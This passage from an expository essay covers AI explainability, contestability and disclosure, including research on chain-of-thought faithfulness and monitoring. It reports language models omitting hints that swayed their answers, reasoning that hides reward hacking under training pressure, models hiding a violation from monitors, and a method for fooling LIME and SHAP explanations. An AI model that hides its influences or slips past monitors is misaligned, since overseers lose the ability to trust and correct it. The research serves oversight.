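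The researchers also had each expert sort 40 cards into groups. Each card named something people might do about an AI system, such as requesting a new decision or disclosing the algorithm to experts. Participants often made one group for transparency or explanation. They rarely made one for contestability, and instead spread the related cards over groups such as appeals, rectification, legal remedies and auditing. Several didn't know the research on contestability, and one preferred the term "redress". The legislation likewise sets out what organisations must disclose in far more detail than how anyone should hear a challenge. All the experts worked in Europe, so some of the pattern may reflect what they were used to. One suggested that because everybody has heard of data protection law, people use it for problems that other laws would solve better.

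They drew two distinctions that the official definitions mostly miss. The first is between *descriptive* explainability, which means understanding how a system works technically, and *normative* explainability, which means understanding the rules and reasons behind its decisions and its use. The second is between contesting a decision in court and contesting it through less formal channels, such as an ombudsman. The researchers think that legislators have neglected the informal channels, though most people who want to challenge a decision will never go to court.

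Schmude and colleagues ended their case study by asking experts what a woman should do if the French welfare agency's fraud-prediction system flags her. The system covers about 13 million households and selects 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. One expert thought that she "doesn't stand a chance", because the indicators count against people like her and she can do hardly anything about them. The system uses logistic regression, one of the easiest models to explain, but the expert believed that it was badly designed on purpose. Another pointed out that such design choices may come from politicians, whom an agency's appeals staff cannot overrule.

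## Whether disclosure produces understanding

The OECD's principle and the Court of Justice's rulings both rely on people understanding what organisations tell them. Researchers have tested this assumption for decades with the documents businesses must give to consumers, and more recently with the reasoning that language models write before they answer.

### Notices and forms

*More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, describes mandated disclosure as possibly the most common and least successful form of regulation in American law. For a disclosure to help, lawmakers have to choose the right facts and companies have to supply them. People then have to notice, read, understand and use the document, usually while trying to do something else, such as buy a house.

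Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe two problems of quantity. *Overload* happens when a single disclosure contains more than a person can take in. *Accumulation* happens when a person receives so many disclosures that even a short, clear one may go unread. Lawmakers easily miss accumulation because they usually consider one disclosure at a time.

There is good evidence that people skip these documents. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked about 48,000 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those left too quickly to read much of it.

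People who read a disclosure may still misunderstand it. In a 2007 study for the Federal Trade Commission, James Lacko and Janis Pappalardo gave recent mortgage customers the standard forms for a hypothetical loan and asked them questions about it. About half couldn't correctly identify the loan amount, and nearly nine in ten couldn't identify the total up-front charges.

But the same study also gives critics of Ben-Shahar and Schneider some of their best evidence. When Lacko and Pappalardo redesigned the form, the share of questions people answered correctly rose from 61% to 80%, so much of the confusion came from the old forms rather than the difficulty of mortgages. Ryan Bubb, who reviewed Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book for the *Michigan Law Review* in 2015, thought its evidence did not justify giving up on disclosure in general.

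A disclosure can also work because it arrives at the right moment. Marianne Bertrand and Adair Morse ran an experiment with a payday lender, which makes small, expensive loans due from the borrower's next wages. Some customers received their cash in an envelope that showed how many dollars in fees they would owe if they kept renewing the loan, and what it would cost to borrow the same amount on a credit card. Over the next four months, these customers borrowed about 11% less often than others. Like the restaurant grades in Los Angeles, the envelope gave people one relevant fact when they could use it. However, the experiment measured borrowing, not understanding, and most customers kept borrowing as before.

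Simplifying a disclosure does not always improve understanding or change behavior. Ben-Shahar and Adam Chilton rewrote a privacy notice for a survey with intimate questions, following expert advice on clear drafting, and also tried a warning label. Neither made much difference to what people understood or revealed. American law now requires credit card statements to show the monthly payment that would clear the balance in three years. Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that this raised the share of accounts paying that amount by only 0.4 percentage points. By contrast, they estimated that the same law's limits on fees saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year.

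These results suggest that a simple disclosure works best when readers already have a question that it answers. Someone choosing a mortgage wants to know what it costs, but few people start a survey wondering who will process their data. The refused loan applicant is relatively well placed to understand a disclosure, because she wants to know what went wrong and already knows her income.

### New York's hiring law

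New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, uses disclosure to regulate software that screens job applicants. Employers can use such a tool only if they have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year and have published a summary of the results. They must also tell candidates, at least ten business days in advance, that they will use the tool and which qualifications it will assess.

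The most important figure in the summary is the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 0.30 and 0.21, so the impact ratio for women is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, though, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 has met its duty to publish.

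A woman whom the tool rejects can learn from this figure that it passes fewer women than men, but not whether it misread her CV. The figure may not describe the employer she applied to, because the city's rules sometimes let auditors use data from other employers that use the same tool.

In practice, few applicants could have found an audit to read. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

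The other employers did not necessarily break the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. A job seeker who finds no report can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, thinks the law doesn't cover it, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of AI auditing and similarly concluded that vague definitions had left auditors, vendors and employers to decide what the law meant in practice.

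In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had received only two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools, staff misdirected three-quarters of them.

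So few employers published bias audits under Local Law 144 that the law is a poor test of whether applicants understand them. It is better evidence that a duty to disclose may produce very little disclosure when employers decide whether it applies to them and the regulator rarely checks.

### What a model writes before it answers

A language model's chain of thought seems to avoid many of these problems. The model writes it for each task, usually in ordinary sentences, and an engineer or another program can read it immediately. But three things have to go right before it helps anyone oversee the model:

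- *Visibility* means that an observer has access to the reasoning. This is transparency applied to a model's reasoning.
- *Faithfulness* means the same here as it did for explanations of the loan refusal, except that it now applies to the model's written reasoning.
- *Monitorability* is the degree to which a given monitor, such as a person or another model, can detect a given behaviour from what it has access to.

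The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" more broadly. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term as how well people can tell from any available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

Suppose a bank's language model refuses an applicant because of her postcode, but writes only that her debts are too high. The reasoning is visible to the bank's staff but unfaithful. If the model does mention the postcode, its reasoning is faithful, but staff who don't realise that a postcode can stand in for race may still miss the problem. The staff might also discover the pattern by comparing many decisions, without reading any reasoning.

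Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than the faithful reasoning, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

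In the same year, Fazl Barez and co-authors argued in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that many researchers were taking models' written reasoning at face value. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that about a quarter of the papers Barez's team surveyed treated this reasoning as making a model interpretable. The share was higher in fields such as medicine and autonomous systems.

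Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava have since replied that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint. Leaving something out is different from misdescribing it, and Miller found that people's own explanations also pick out only one or two causes. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a false account, but the distinction doesn't help an overseer much if the missing cause is the one she needs to know about.

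### When a monitor has the answer

Li and colleagues ran two studies to show that evidence about one of these properties does not settle the others. In the first, language models analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The main model was DeepSeek-14B, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

Researchers first looked for signs that a model's written reasoning reflected its internal processing. Using probes on the model's activations, they could tell whether the text included steps such as identifying a flaw. But a simple classifier that read only the words did about as well, so the probes may have detected only the model reading its own text.

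They then removed the part of the activations that the probe used to identify flaws. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they removed random parts. This is some evidence that the information affects the answer, but it is weak because the difference could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.051) and they could compare the verdicts before and after in only 36 of the 59 cases.

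The next question was whether a monitor could judge the analyses. The monitor was a jury of three OpenAI models, which saw the code, the written reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. It had to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. Since "correct" was the most common label, a rule that always chose it provides a baseline:

| Model that wrote the analyses | Analyses | Jury's accuracy | Accuracy of always choosing "correct" |
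|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-14B | 59 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| QwQ-32B | 54 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

The jury correctly labeled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses, and usually called the others partially correct. In one case, it accepted a model's coherent but technically wrong argument that certain characters would make a program write past the end of its allotted memory. The jury also marked down 17 of the 31 correct analyses from DeepSeek-14B.

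The jury probably did not fail only because the task was impossible. A second expert, who had the same information, agreed moderately well with the person who wrote the original labels. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the two people scored 0.56, while the jury scored about 0.15 with either of them.

These results come from small samples. With 59 cases, a simple 95% confidence interval for the 0.42 runs from about 0.30 to 0.55, so the jury may not be worse than the baseline. The researchers also deliberately included more cases on which monitors make mistakes, so 0.42 does not estimate how a jury would do on ordinary cases. One member of the team provided the labels, apart from the second expert's review of DeepSeek-14B.

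The jurors were also older models. A jury with one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did better when it only had to separate correct analyses from the rest. It scored 0.71 on DeepSeek-14B, against a baseline of 0.53, although Google's model returned usable votes on only 15 of the 59 cases. Li and colleagues accept that newer models may make better monitors. The study shows that a monitor can have all the relevant information and still fail, but it provides little evidence of how often the best current monitors would fail.

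### When a monitor succeeds anyway

The second study used 398 multiple-choice questions and hints like those in Chen's experiments. One question asked what Pope Urban II's remarks about Jerusalem illustrated. DeepSeek-14B correctly chose pilgrimage, but switched to trade routes when the prompt added that a Stanford professor preferred that answer. The model switched from the right answer to the professor's wrong one on 48 questions.

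Li and colleagues gave another model, GPT-5.4, the questions, written reasoning, final answers and answer key for 22 cases. The hint had changed the answer in half of them, and GPT-5.4 classified all 22 cases correctly. With so few cases, its true accuracy on similar ones could be as low as about 85%.

The monitor didn't need the model's reasoning, although the result looks like a success for reading it. The final answer matched the professor's in every changed case and the key in every unchanged case, so anyone with the key could get a perfect score by looking only at the final answers.

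The monitor's success also did not show that the reasoning was faithful. The text mentioned the professor in 73% of the cases the researchers examined, but mentioning an influence does not prove that the text describes how it worked. The researchers ran seven tests to find a small part of the network responsible for the switch, copying activations from a run without the hint into a run with it. None of the tests reliably isolated one. The influence might be spread across the network, or the methods might be too crude to find such a part. The tests therefore leave open whether the reasoning was faithful.

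Li and colleagues chose the 22 cases only from those in which copying activations had already produced a large effect, so the monitor's perfect score may not hold for the full set of questions.

They propose that anyone who makes a claim about written reasoning should state which links they have tested and which they only assume. Suppose a university wants to use DeepSeek-14B as a tutor. On this evidence, the university could use the monitor to flag answers swayed by a professor's supposed opinion, at least in cases like these, but it could not present the written reasoning to students as an account of how the model reached its answers.

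### Five conditions for useful monitoring

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, break the argument for monitoring a model's reasoning into five conditions. They then suggest what developers should disclose about each one. They audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind using system cards and research published up to October 2026, and all three got the same marks:

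| Condition | What developers should disclose | What the three disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes out its reasoning, and needs to for complex tasks | Raw reasoning and relevant details of the model's architecture, to qualified outsiders | Part |
| People can read the reasoning | A legibility score | Part |
| The reasoning reflects the computation | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test | Part |
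| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes it | Part |
| Reading the reasoning adds something to watching the model's actions | How much better monitors do when they can read it | Full |

Davies and Bearman are encouraged that at least one developer has reported on every item. But on four of the five items, no developer has reported fully. "Part" often means that a developer tested only one kind of task or released only summaries. Developers also use different tests, so it is hard to tell whose model is easier to monitor.

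A model's reasoning can be legible even when the model is hard to monitor. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as Davies and Bearman quote it, describes monitoring the model as "more challenging compared to past models" but calls its reasoning "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". These statements are compatible because a monitor may be able to read every sentence and still not find the evidence it needs.

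OpenAI has published more detail about how this can happen. Its tests build on Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, who found that monitors do better when they can read a model's reasoning than when they see only its actions. In these tests, one model performs a task and a second model answers a question about what it did, such as whether a hint influenced it. The score is

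$$\text{g-mean}^2=\text{TPR}\times\text{TNR},$$

where TPR is the share of cases with the behaviour that the monitor catches, and TNR is the share of cases without it that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, because it never clears anybody.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors got less information from Astra's reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across most lengths. Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often nearly empty, so it frequently lacked the evidence the monitors needed. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more.

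The gap remained in one set of health questions, where a change the researchers made to the prompt affected the answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Chen and colleagues had found much the same problem in 2025.

According to the card, monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with Sol, partly because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. In another test, Astra was simply worse than Sol at concealing a violation. Monitors that could read the reasoning still did substantially better overall than those that saw only actions.

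Real incidents also suggest that the reasoning is useful. After OpenAI's agents took part in a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI said its reasoning monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running. But in a report on a different incident, OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" beside its agents' reasoning. Davies and Bearman presume that OpenAI thought readers could not follow the original reasoning.

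### Why the text may reveal less

The first of the five conditions may be the most fragile. If a model can solve a problem without writing anything down, its written reasoning need not show how it solved it. AISI measured this ability with maths problems, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

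AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Better-trained base models and some architecture changes improved the ability to reason without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, because a model that can leave something out may not do so. It still expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

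Training can also weaken the link between what a model does and what it writes. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes Google's analysis of *reward hacking* in a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's reasoning. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing what its developers wanted. The reasoning left out 11.2% of the hacks at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end, although signs of hacking in the solutions had become more common. In a comparable run without that pressure, hacking was mentioned in the reasoning about as often throughout. This was a single run and not part of any production model, but it shows why a developer should not take cleaner reasoning as proof of better behaviour.

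Outsiders can check few of these findings, because most come from developers' own tests on reasoning that the public never sees in full. Companies have reasons to keep it private, since competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders. Several developers have set a precedent by sharing raw reasoning with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for a pilot assessment in early 2026.

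They also hope publishing the figures will give developers a reason to keep their models monitorable. Astra's system card was clear enough that journalists and a US senator understood the problem and pressed OpenAI about it, but OpenAI had still released the model.

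## Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

A person who understands an explanation still has to work out from it whether the decision was wrong. This is hard if the explanation misdescribes how the system reached the decision, so researchers have spent years testing explanation methods. But even an accurate explanation can fail to show that a decision was wrong. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals all described the bank's scorecard correctly, and none of these explanations included the fact that the bank had the wrong income for the applicant.

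### Explanations that only look right

*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) repeats Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's distinction between a *plausible* explanation, which seems reasonable to a human reader, and a *faithful* one. Researchers once relied heavily on plausibility to judge *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a neural network's classification. If the map for a photograph of a bird highlighted the bird, the method seemed to work.

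In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests that don't rely on judging the maps by eye. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting from the output end, which gradually erased what the network had learned. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the answers. If a saliency map reflects what a network has learned, it should change substantially in both tests.

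Maps from two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same when the researchers randomised the weights. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any learning. Two simpler methods, gradients and GradCAM, passed the test. Some others gave mixed results. A viewer could still make out the bird after much of the network had been randomised, but the values showing which parts of the image counted for or against the classification no longer bore any relation to the originals. Passing does not prove that a method is faithful, because a map can depend on a network's weights and still misrepresent how the network uses them.

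LIME and SHAP have a weakness that a dishonest company could exploit. Both methods run the model on altered versions of a case, and many of these are combinations of features that no real person would have. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that recognises such artificial cases and treats them differently:

$$e(x)=\begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case,}\\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

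Here $f$ is a biased model and $\psi$ is a harmless one. In one experiment with the COMPAS data, $f$ predicted risk purely from whether a defendant was African American, while $\psi$ used an irrelevant feature the researchers had made up. The racist model scored every real defendant, but LIME and SHAP mostly sampled the harmless one, and Slack and colleagues report that the resulting explanations looked innocuous. They did the same with German lending data, using a model that considered only gender.

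This trick requires deliberate fraud, and an inspector with the source code could probably spot it. Researchers have also proposed defences, including *SHLIME* (2025).

Honest users have trouble too, because explanation methods often disagree about which features mattered. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) reports that 84% of the data scientists interviewed had run into this in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. More agreement might reassure users even when the explanations are wrong.

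### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this disagreement matters most when the two sides want different things. A developer debugging her own model wants the most revealing explanation she can get, but a bank that has refused an applicant would rather give an explanation that the applicant can't use against it.

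They argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output. The bank therefore doesn't have to lie. It can try several reasonable methods, settings and models until it finds an explanation that suits it. Their experiments suggest that it would have plenty of choice:

- With a common type of black-box model and German credit data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations.
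- For one applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for another.
- On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently depending on which model had made it.
- SHAP explanations of a breast cancer classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same classifier trained on random labels.

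The bank can also choose whom to compare the applicant with. In the earlier calculation, SHAP compared her with all applicants. Suppose the bank compares her only with people in the same recorded income band, who average 40 points for income, 32 for credit history and 25 for debt:

| Comparison group | Income | Credit history | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Same recorded income band | 0 | −12 | 0 |

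Both rows are accurate. Here, comparing people with others on similar incomes would leave the one wrong figure out of the explanation, although the comparison sounds fair.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations of this kind are trivial or harmful when the parties are opponents. That seems too strong, since a selective explanation can still be correct, and anyone able to run the model can check it. But they argue persuasively that an examiner who can run the model doesn't need the bank's explanations and would do better to test the model directly, for instance by comparing its decisions for men and women. They leave open how much an examiner could establish this way.

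### Recent tests of faithfulness

*A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) still describes LIME and SHAP as popular but fragile. They do much better than chance, though how much better depends on the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested explanations across many models that predict about equally well. On California house prices, SHAP and LIME each failed the paper's faithfulness test 6% of the time. On wine quality, where the 11 chemical measurements are correlated, SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. On a finer measure, where random explanations score about 0, SHAP and LIME scored 0.63 and 0.71 for houses but only 0.29 and 0.31 for wine. Financial data also contain many correlated features, such as income and savings, so the wine result may be the better guide for banks.

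*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP on 116 features inside a language model by changing each feature and observing the effect. SHAP's scores were moderately correlated with the size of the effect (0.26 and 0.28 in two setups) but had no detectable relation to its direction. An applicant given such an explanation might learn that her income mattered, but not whether it helped or hurt her.

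It is also unclear how to measure faithfulness. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), accepted measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. *Sufficiency* is about whether the highlighted features are enough to reproduce the output by themselves, and *comprehensiveness* is about how much the output changes without them. Suppose a network estimates an applicant's risk of default, and we want to know whether "income" or "credit history" is the more faithful explanation:

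| What the network sees | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Everything | 0.90 |
| Only income | 0.80 |
| Only credit history | 0.50 |
| Everything except income | 0.85 |
| Everything except credit history | 0.80 |

Income alone nearly reproduces the estimate, so it does better on sufficiency. But hiding income changes the estimate by only 0.05, while hiding credit history changes it by 0.10, so credit history does better on comprehensiveness. An auditor certifying that a bank's explanations are faithful would first have to decide which measure to use.

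### Ways for a decision to be wrong

Freiesleben and colleagues argue in a May 2026 paper that an explanation that passes all of these tests would still not usually justify reversing a decision, even if its reader has sound common sense.

A bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know this in advance, so it estimates the probability that someone will repay and lends if the estimate is above a cut-off. Freiesleben and colleagues compare three decisions:

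- $d^*$ is the decision the bank would make if it knew whether she was going to repay.
- $d(x)$ is the decision it would make if it knew her true features $x$ and the true probability that people with those features repay.
- $\hat d(\tilde x)$ is the decision it actually makes, using its model's estimate and the features $\tilde x$ in its file.

A refusal is *normatively contestable* if $\hat d(\tilde x)\neq d^*$, meaning the bank refused someone who would have repaid. It is *epistemically contestable* if $\hat d(\tilde x)\neq d(x)$, meaning the applicant's real circumstances met the bank's own standard. It is *somewhere contestable* if the bank's model would make the wrong decision about somebody with similar features, whether or not it is wrong about the applicant.

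Someone with a terrible financial record might be about to win the lottery and repay everything. Refusing him is normatively contestable but not epistemically contestable, because nobody could have known he would win. Refusing the applicant whose income was recorded wrongly is epistemically contestable, provided that the scorecard predicts repayment well. These definitions accept the bank's aims and cut-off as given, so they don't cover a complaint that the cut-off is unfair.

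### Errors somewhere nearby

People often suspect an error because an explanation conflicts with common sense. For example, Freiesleben and colleagues trained an overfitted model on German credit data. It rejected an applicant who wanted to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382, even though asking for slightly more money shouldn't make someone a better credit risk.

The model has clearly made a mistake, since two almost identical applications should get the same answer. But that answer may be to accept both or to refuse both. If the bank should refuse both, the mistake was to accept the imaginary application for 1,382, and the real applicant has no grounds to challenge the refusal.

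Freiesleben and colleagues show that this can happen even when the explanation is perfectly faithful and the intuition is correct. In a slightly adapted version of their example, each applicant has a single feature $x$ between 0 and 1, which equals the true probability that the person will repay. The cut-off is 0.5. The bank's model estimates the probability as $2x$ when $x$ is below 0.5 and as $2-2x$ otherwise:

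| $x$ (true probability) | Model's estimate | Bank's decision | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | refuse | refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | accept | refuse |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | accept | accept |

The applicant at 0.20 could use a counterfactual to show that the bank would accept a very similar applicant at 0.26. She would have found a real error, but one that favours the other applicant.

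The applicant at 0.60 illustrates the problem with LIME. Around that point, the model's estimate falls as $x$ rises, although the true probability increases. LIME would reveal this, and anyone who knew that a higher $x$ was better could infer that the model's estimates were wrong. But the decision is still right, because the true probability and the estimate are both above the cut-off.

They reach a similar conclusion about *Anchors*, a method that finds a rule that is enough to determine the model's decision in nearly all similar cases. In another example with the German data, the rule combined certain types of current account with a loan lasting more than 31 months, and the model refused all 83 people in the training data who fitted it. Suppose a loan officer believes that people with good savings should get long loans. Ten people fitted both this rule and the one *Anchors* found, so if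 the officer is right, the model is wrong about those ten.

An applicant who is one of the ten has a much better case than this suggests, because if the officer's rule is correct and covers her, the bank should have accepted her. Freiesleben and colleagues avoid this case in their counterexample by choosing someone the rule doesn't cover. But an applicant whom the rule does cover can prove the mistake with the rule and her savings, so she doesn't need the Anchor.

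Most models make mistakes about somebody, so a bank can't reverse every refusal that has an error nearby.

### Evidence for reversing a decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal. The simplest is a wrong fact in the file, as in the refused loan. To find it, an applicant needs to see her data and try the model with different values, which they call *what-if* access. If the correct value changes the result, the bank can defend the refusal only by rejecting its model's new result.

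Another kind is *overruling evidence*, a relevant fact that the model doesn't use. For example, if a program flags a student for cheating, the student could produce early drafts or handwritten notes. The model can't process evidence it wasn't built to use, so the student has to persuade a person that it matters.

Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, if the probabilities are accurate. But the theorem seems to hold in general only for a cut-off of 50%. Suppose 94% of people with a certain record repay and the bank requires 90%. It accepts them all, and 6% of its decisions are wrong. A new document then divides the applicants into two equal groups, one certain to repay and one with an 88% chance. The bank now refuses everyone in the riskier group, including the 88% who would have repaid,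 so the share of wrong decisions rises to 44%. A cautious bank may still prefer this result because it avoids all the bad loans.

Finally, *predictive multiplicity* occurs when equally accurate models, like those in Rudin's Rashomon set, disagree about the same person. One process can produce many such models because developers make some choices arbitrarily, such as which random numbers to start training with.

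Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, of which 30 accept an applicant and 70 refuse her. If the correct decision is to accept her, 70 of the models are wrong. If the correct decision is to refuse her, 30 are wrong. Either way, at least 30% of them are wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues express this as

$$P(\hat d\neq d)\;\ge\;\min\{P(\hat d=1),\,P(\hat d=0)\},$$

where 1 means accept and 0 means refuse. Here the estimated bound is min{0.30, 0.70} = 0.30.

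The bound relies on demanding assumptions. The bank's data about her must be correct. The 100 models and the model the bank uses must all be random draws from those its development process could have produced. If the bank has good reason to think its chosen model is better than the others, the argument fails. Estimates from small samples also tend to be too low.

The 0.30 is a lower limit on the chance that a randomly drawn model gets the applicant's case wrong. She could easily misread it as the chance that refusing her was a mistake. But if the correct decision is to refuse her, all 70 refusals are right, and the only errors are the 30 approvals.

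Agreement between the models also does not prove that they are right. If the bank gave all 100 models an income of 28,000 euros for the woman who earns 31,000, they might all refuse her. The estimated bound would then be zero, even though the decision was wrong.

Freiesleben and colleagues count multiplicity as a ground for reversing a decision. It seems more convincing as evidence that a refusal depended partly on luck, which is a good reason for someone to review the case.

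### Enough for a review

Somebody who asks for a second look needs less evidence than somebody who demands the loan. Huang and Grote distinguish a *triggering* standard, which requires enough evidence to show a serious possibility of error, from an *overturn* standard, which requires enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard. Their paper, from August 2026, doesn't discuss the one by Freiesleben and colleagues, but much of the apparent disagreement between them comes from this choice. The two standards might apply like this:

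| Evidence | Enough for a review? | Enough for a reversal? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank would have accepted her if she had asked to borrow slightly more | Perhaps | No |
| 30 of 100 equally good models accept her | Probably | Doubtful |
| Her payslips show 31,000 euros, which raises her score to 100 | Yes | Yes |

Whether an explanation shows that a decision was perhaps wrong depends on what counts as a serious possibility of error. If an odd result in any case similar to the applicant's were enough, almost everyone could demand a review.

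In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and a counterfactual shows that the prediction depends on his being vegan. Vegan diets can lead to iron deficiency, which causes fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to leave people with too much iron, so he can argue that the pattern doesn't apply to him. Freiesleben and colleagues would presumably treat his diagnosis as overruling evidence. The two accounts therefore agree that he has grounds to contest the prediction, and the counterfactual helps him see which fact to bring up.

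Discrimination is different because the wrong lies in what influenced the decision, so an explanation can show it directly. Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside. Suppose a company would have hired Kenji if he had been white. He has grounds to challenge the decision even if the model predicts well, and even if another year of experience would also have got him the job.

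Huang and Grote are still pessimistic about counterfactuals as organisations now use them. A company that can choose which counterfactual to send Kenji will probably send the one about the year of experience. Checking for every forbidden influence would also take a lot of work. A candidate might still be rejected if she were white or if she were a man, but get an interview if she were both. Combinations of features therefore need checking too, and their number grows exponentially with the number of features.

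One proposal is to let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a caseworker. The limit would make it harder to copy the model or extract other people's data, but some people would use up their questions without finding the problem.

They largely agree with Freiesleben and colleagues about wrong data. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because it has the wrong figure for her debt-to-income ratio. She might discover the error from a counterfactual that happened to mention the ratio, but it would be much easier for the bank to show her its record and ask whether it was right.

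The same applies to the refused loan. If the letter says only that the applicant's income was too low, she will naturally conclude that the bank requires an income above 31,000 euros. She can see the mistake only if the bank also shows her the income it recorded.

### Evidence in court

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that research and regulation have concentrated on explanations and neglected people's access to evidence. The paper lists five ways in which a challenge can fail, which for the loan might look like this:

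1. *Opacity*: the bank gives no reason for the refusal.
2. *Explanation without evidence*: the applicant learns that her income was too low but can't check the figure.
3. *Evidence without forum*: she has her payslips, but nobody at the bank hears appeals.
4. *Forum without standards*: somebody hears her appeal but can reject it on any grounds.
5. *Standards without remedies*: the bank admits its mistake and changes nothing.

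Most explanation requirements address only opacity. To find out how much evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025, covering areas such as employment, credit, housing and criminal justice. A case counted as a success if it ended in, for example, a favourable judgment, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000. Forty-eight cases were still going on. The other 120 turned out as follows:

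| Access to evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full or partial | 101 | 8 | 93% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

The quality of the explanation made no obvious difference. When people had access to evidence, 34 of 36 cases succeeded where the organisation had given a detailed explanation, and 33 of 35 succeeded where it had given none. All four cases in which people had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence failed.

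Stewart acknowledges that these figures do not show that access to evidence caused the successes. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove. People may drop a case when the evidence reveals no wrongdoing, and companies may settle when the evidence looks damaging. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure in cases that already look strong. Government agencies, which have money and legal powers that most people lack, had access to evidence in all their completed cases.

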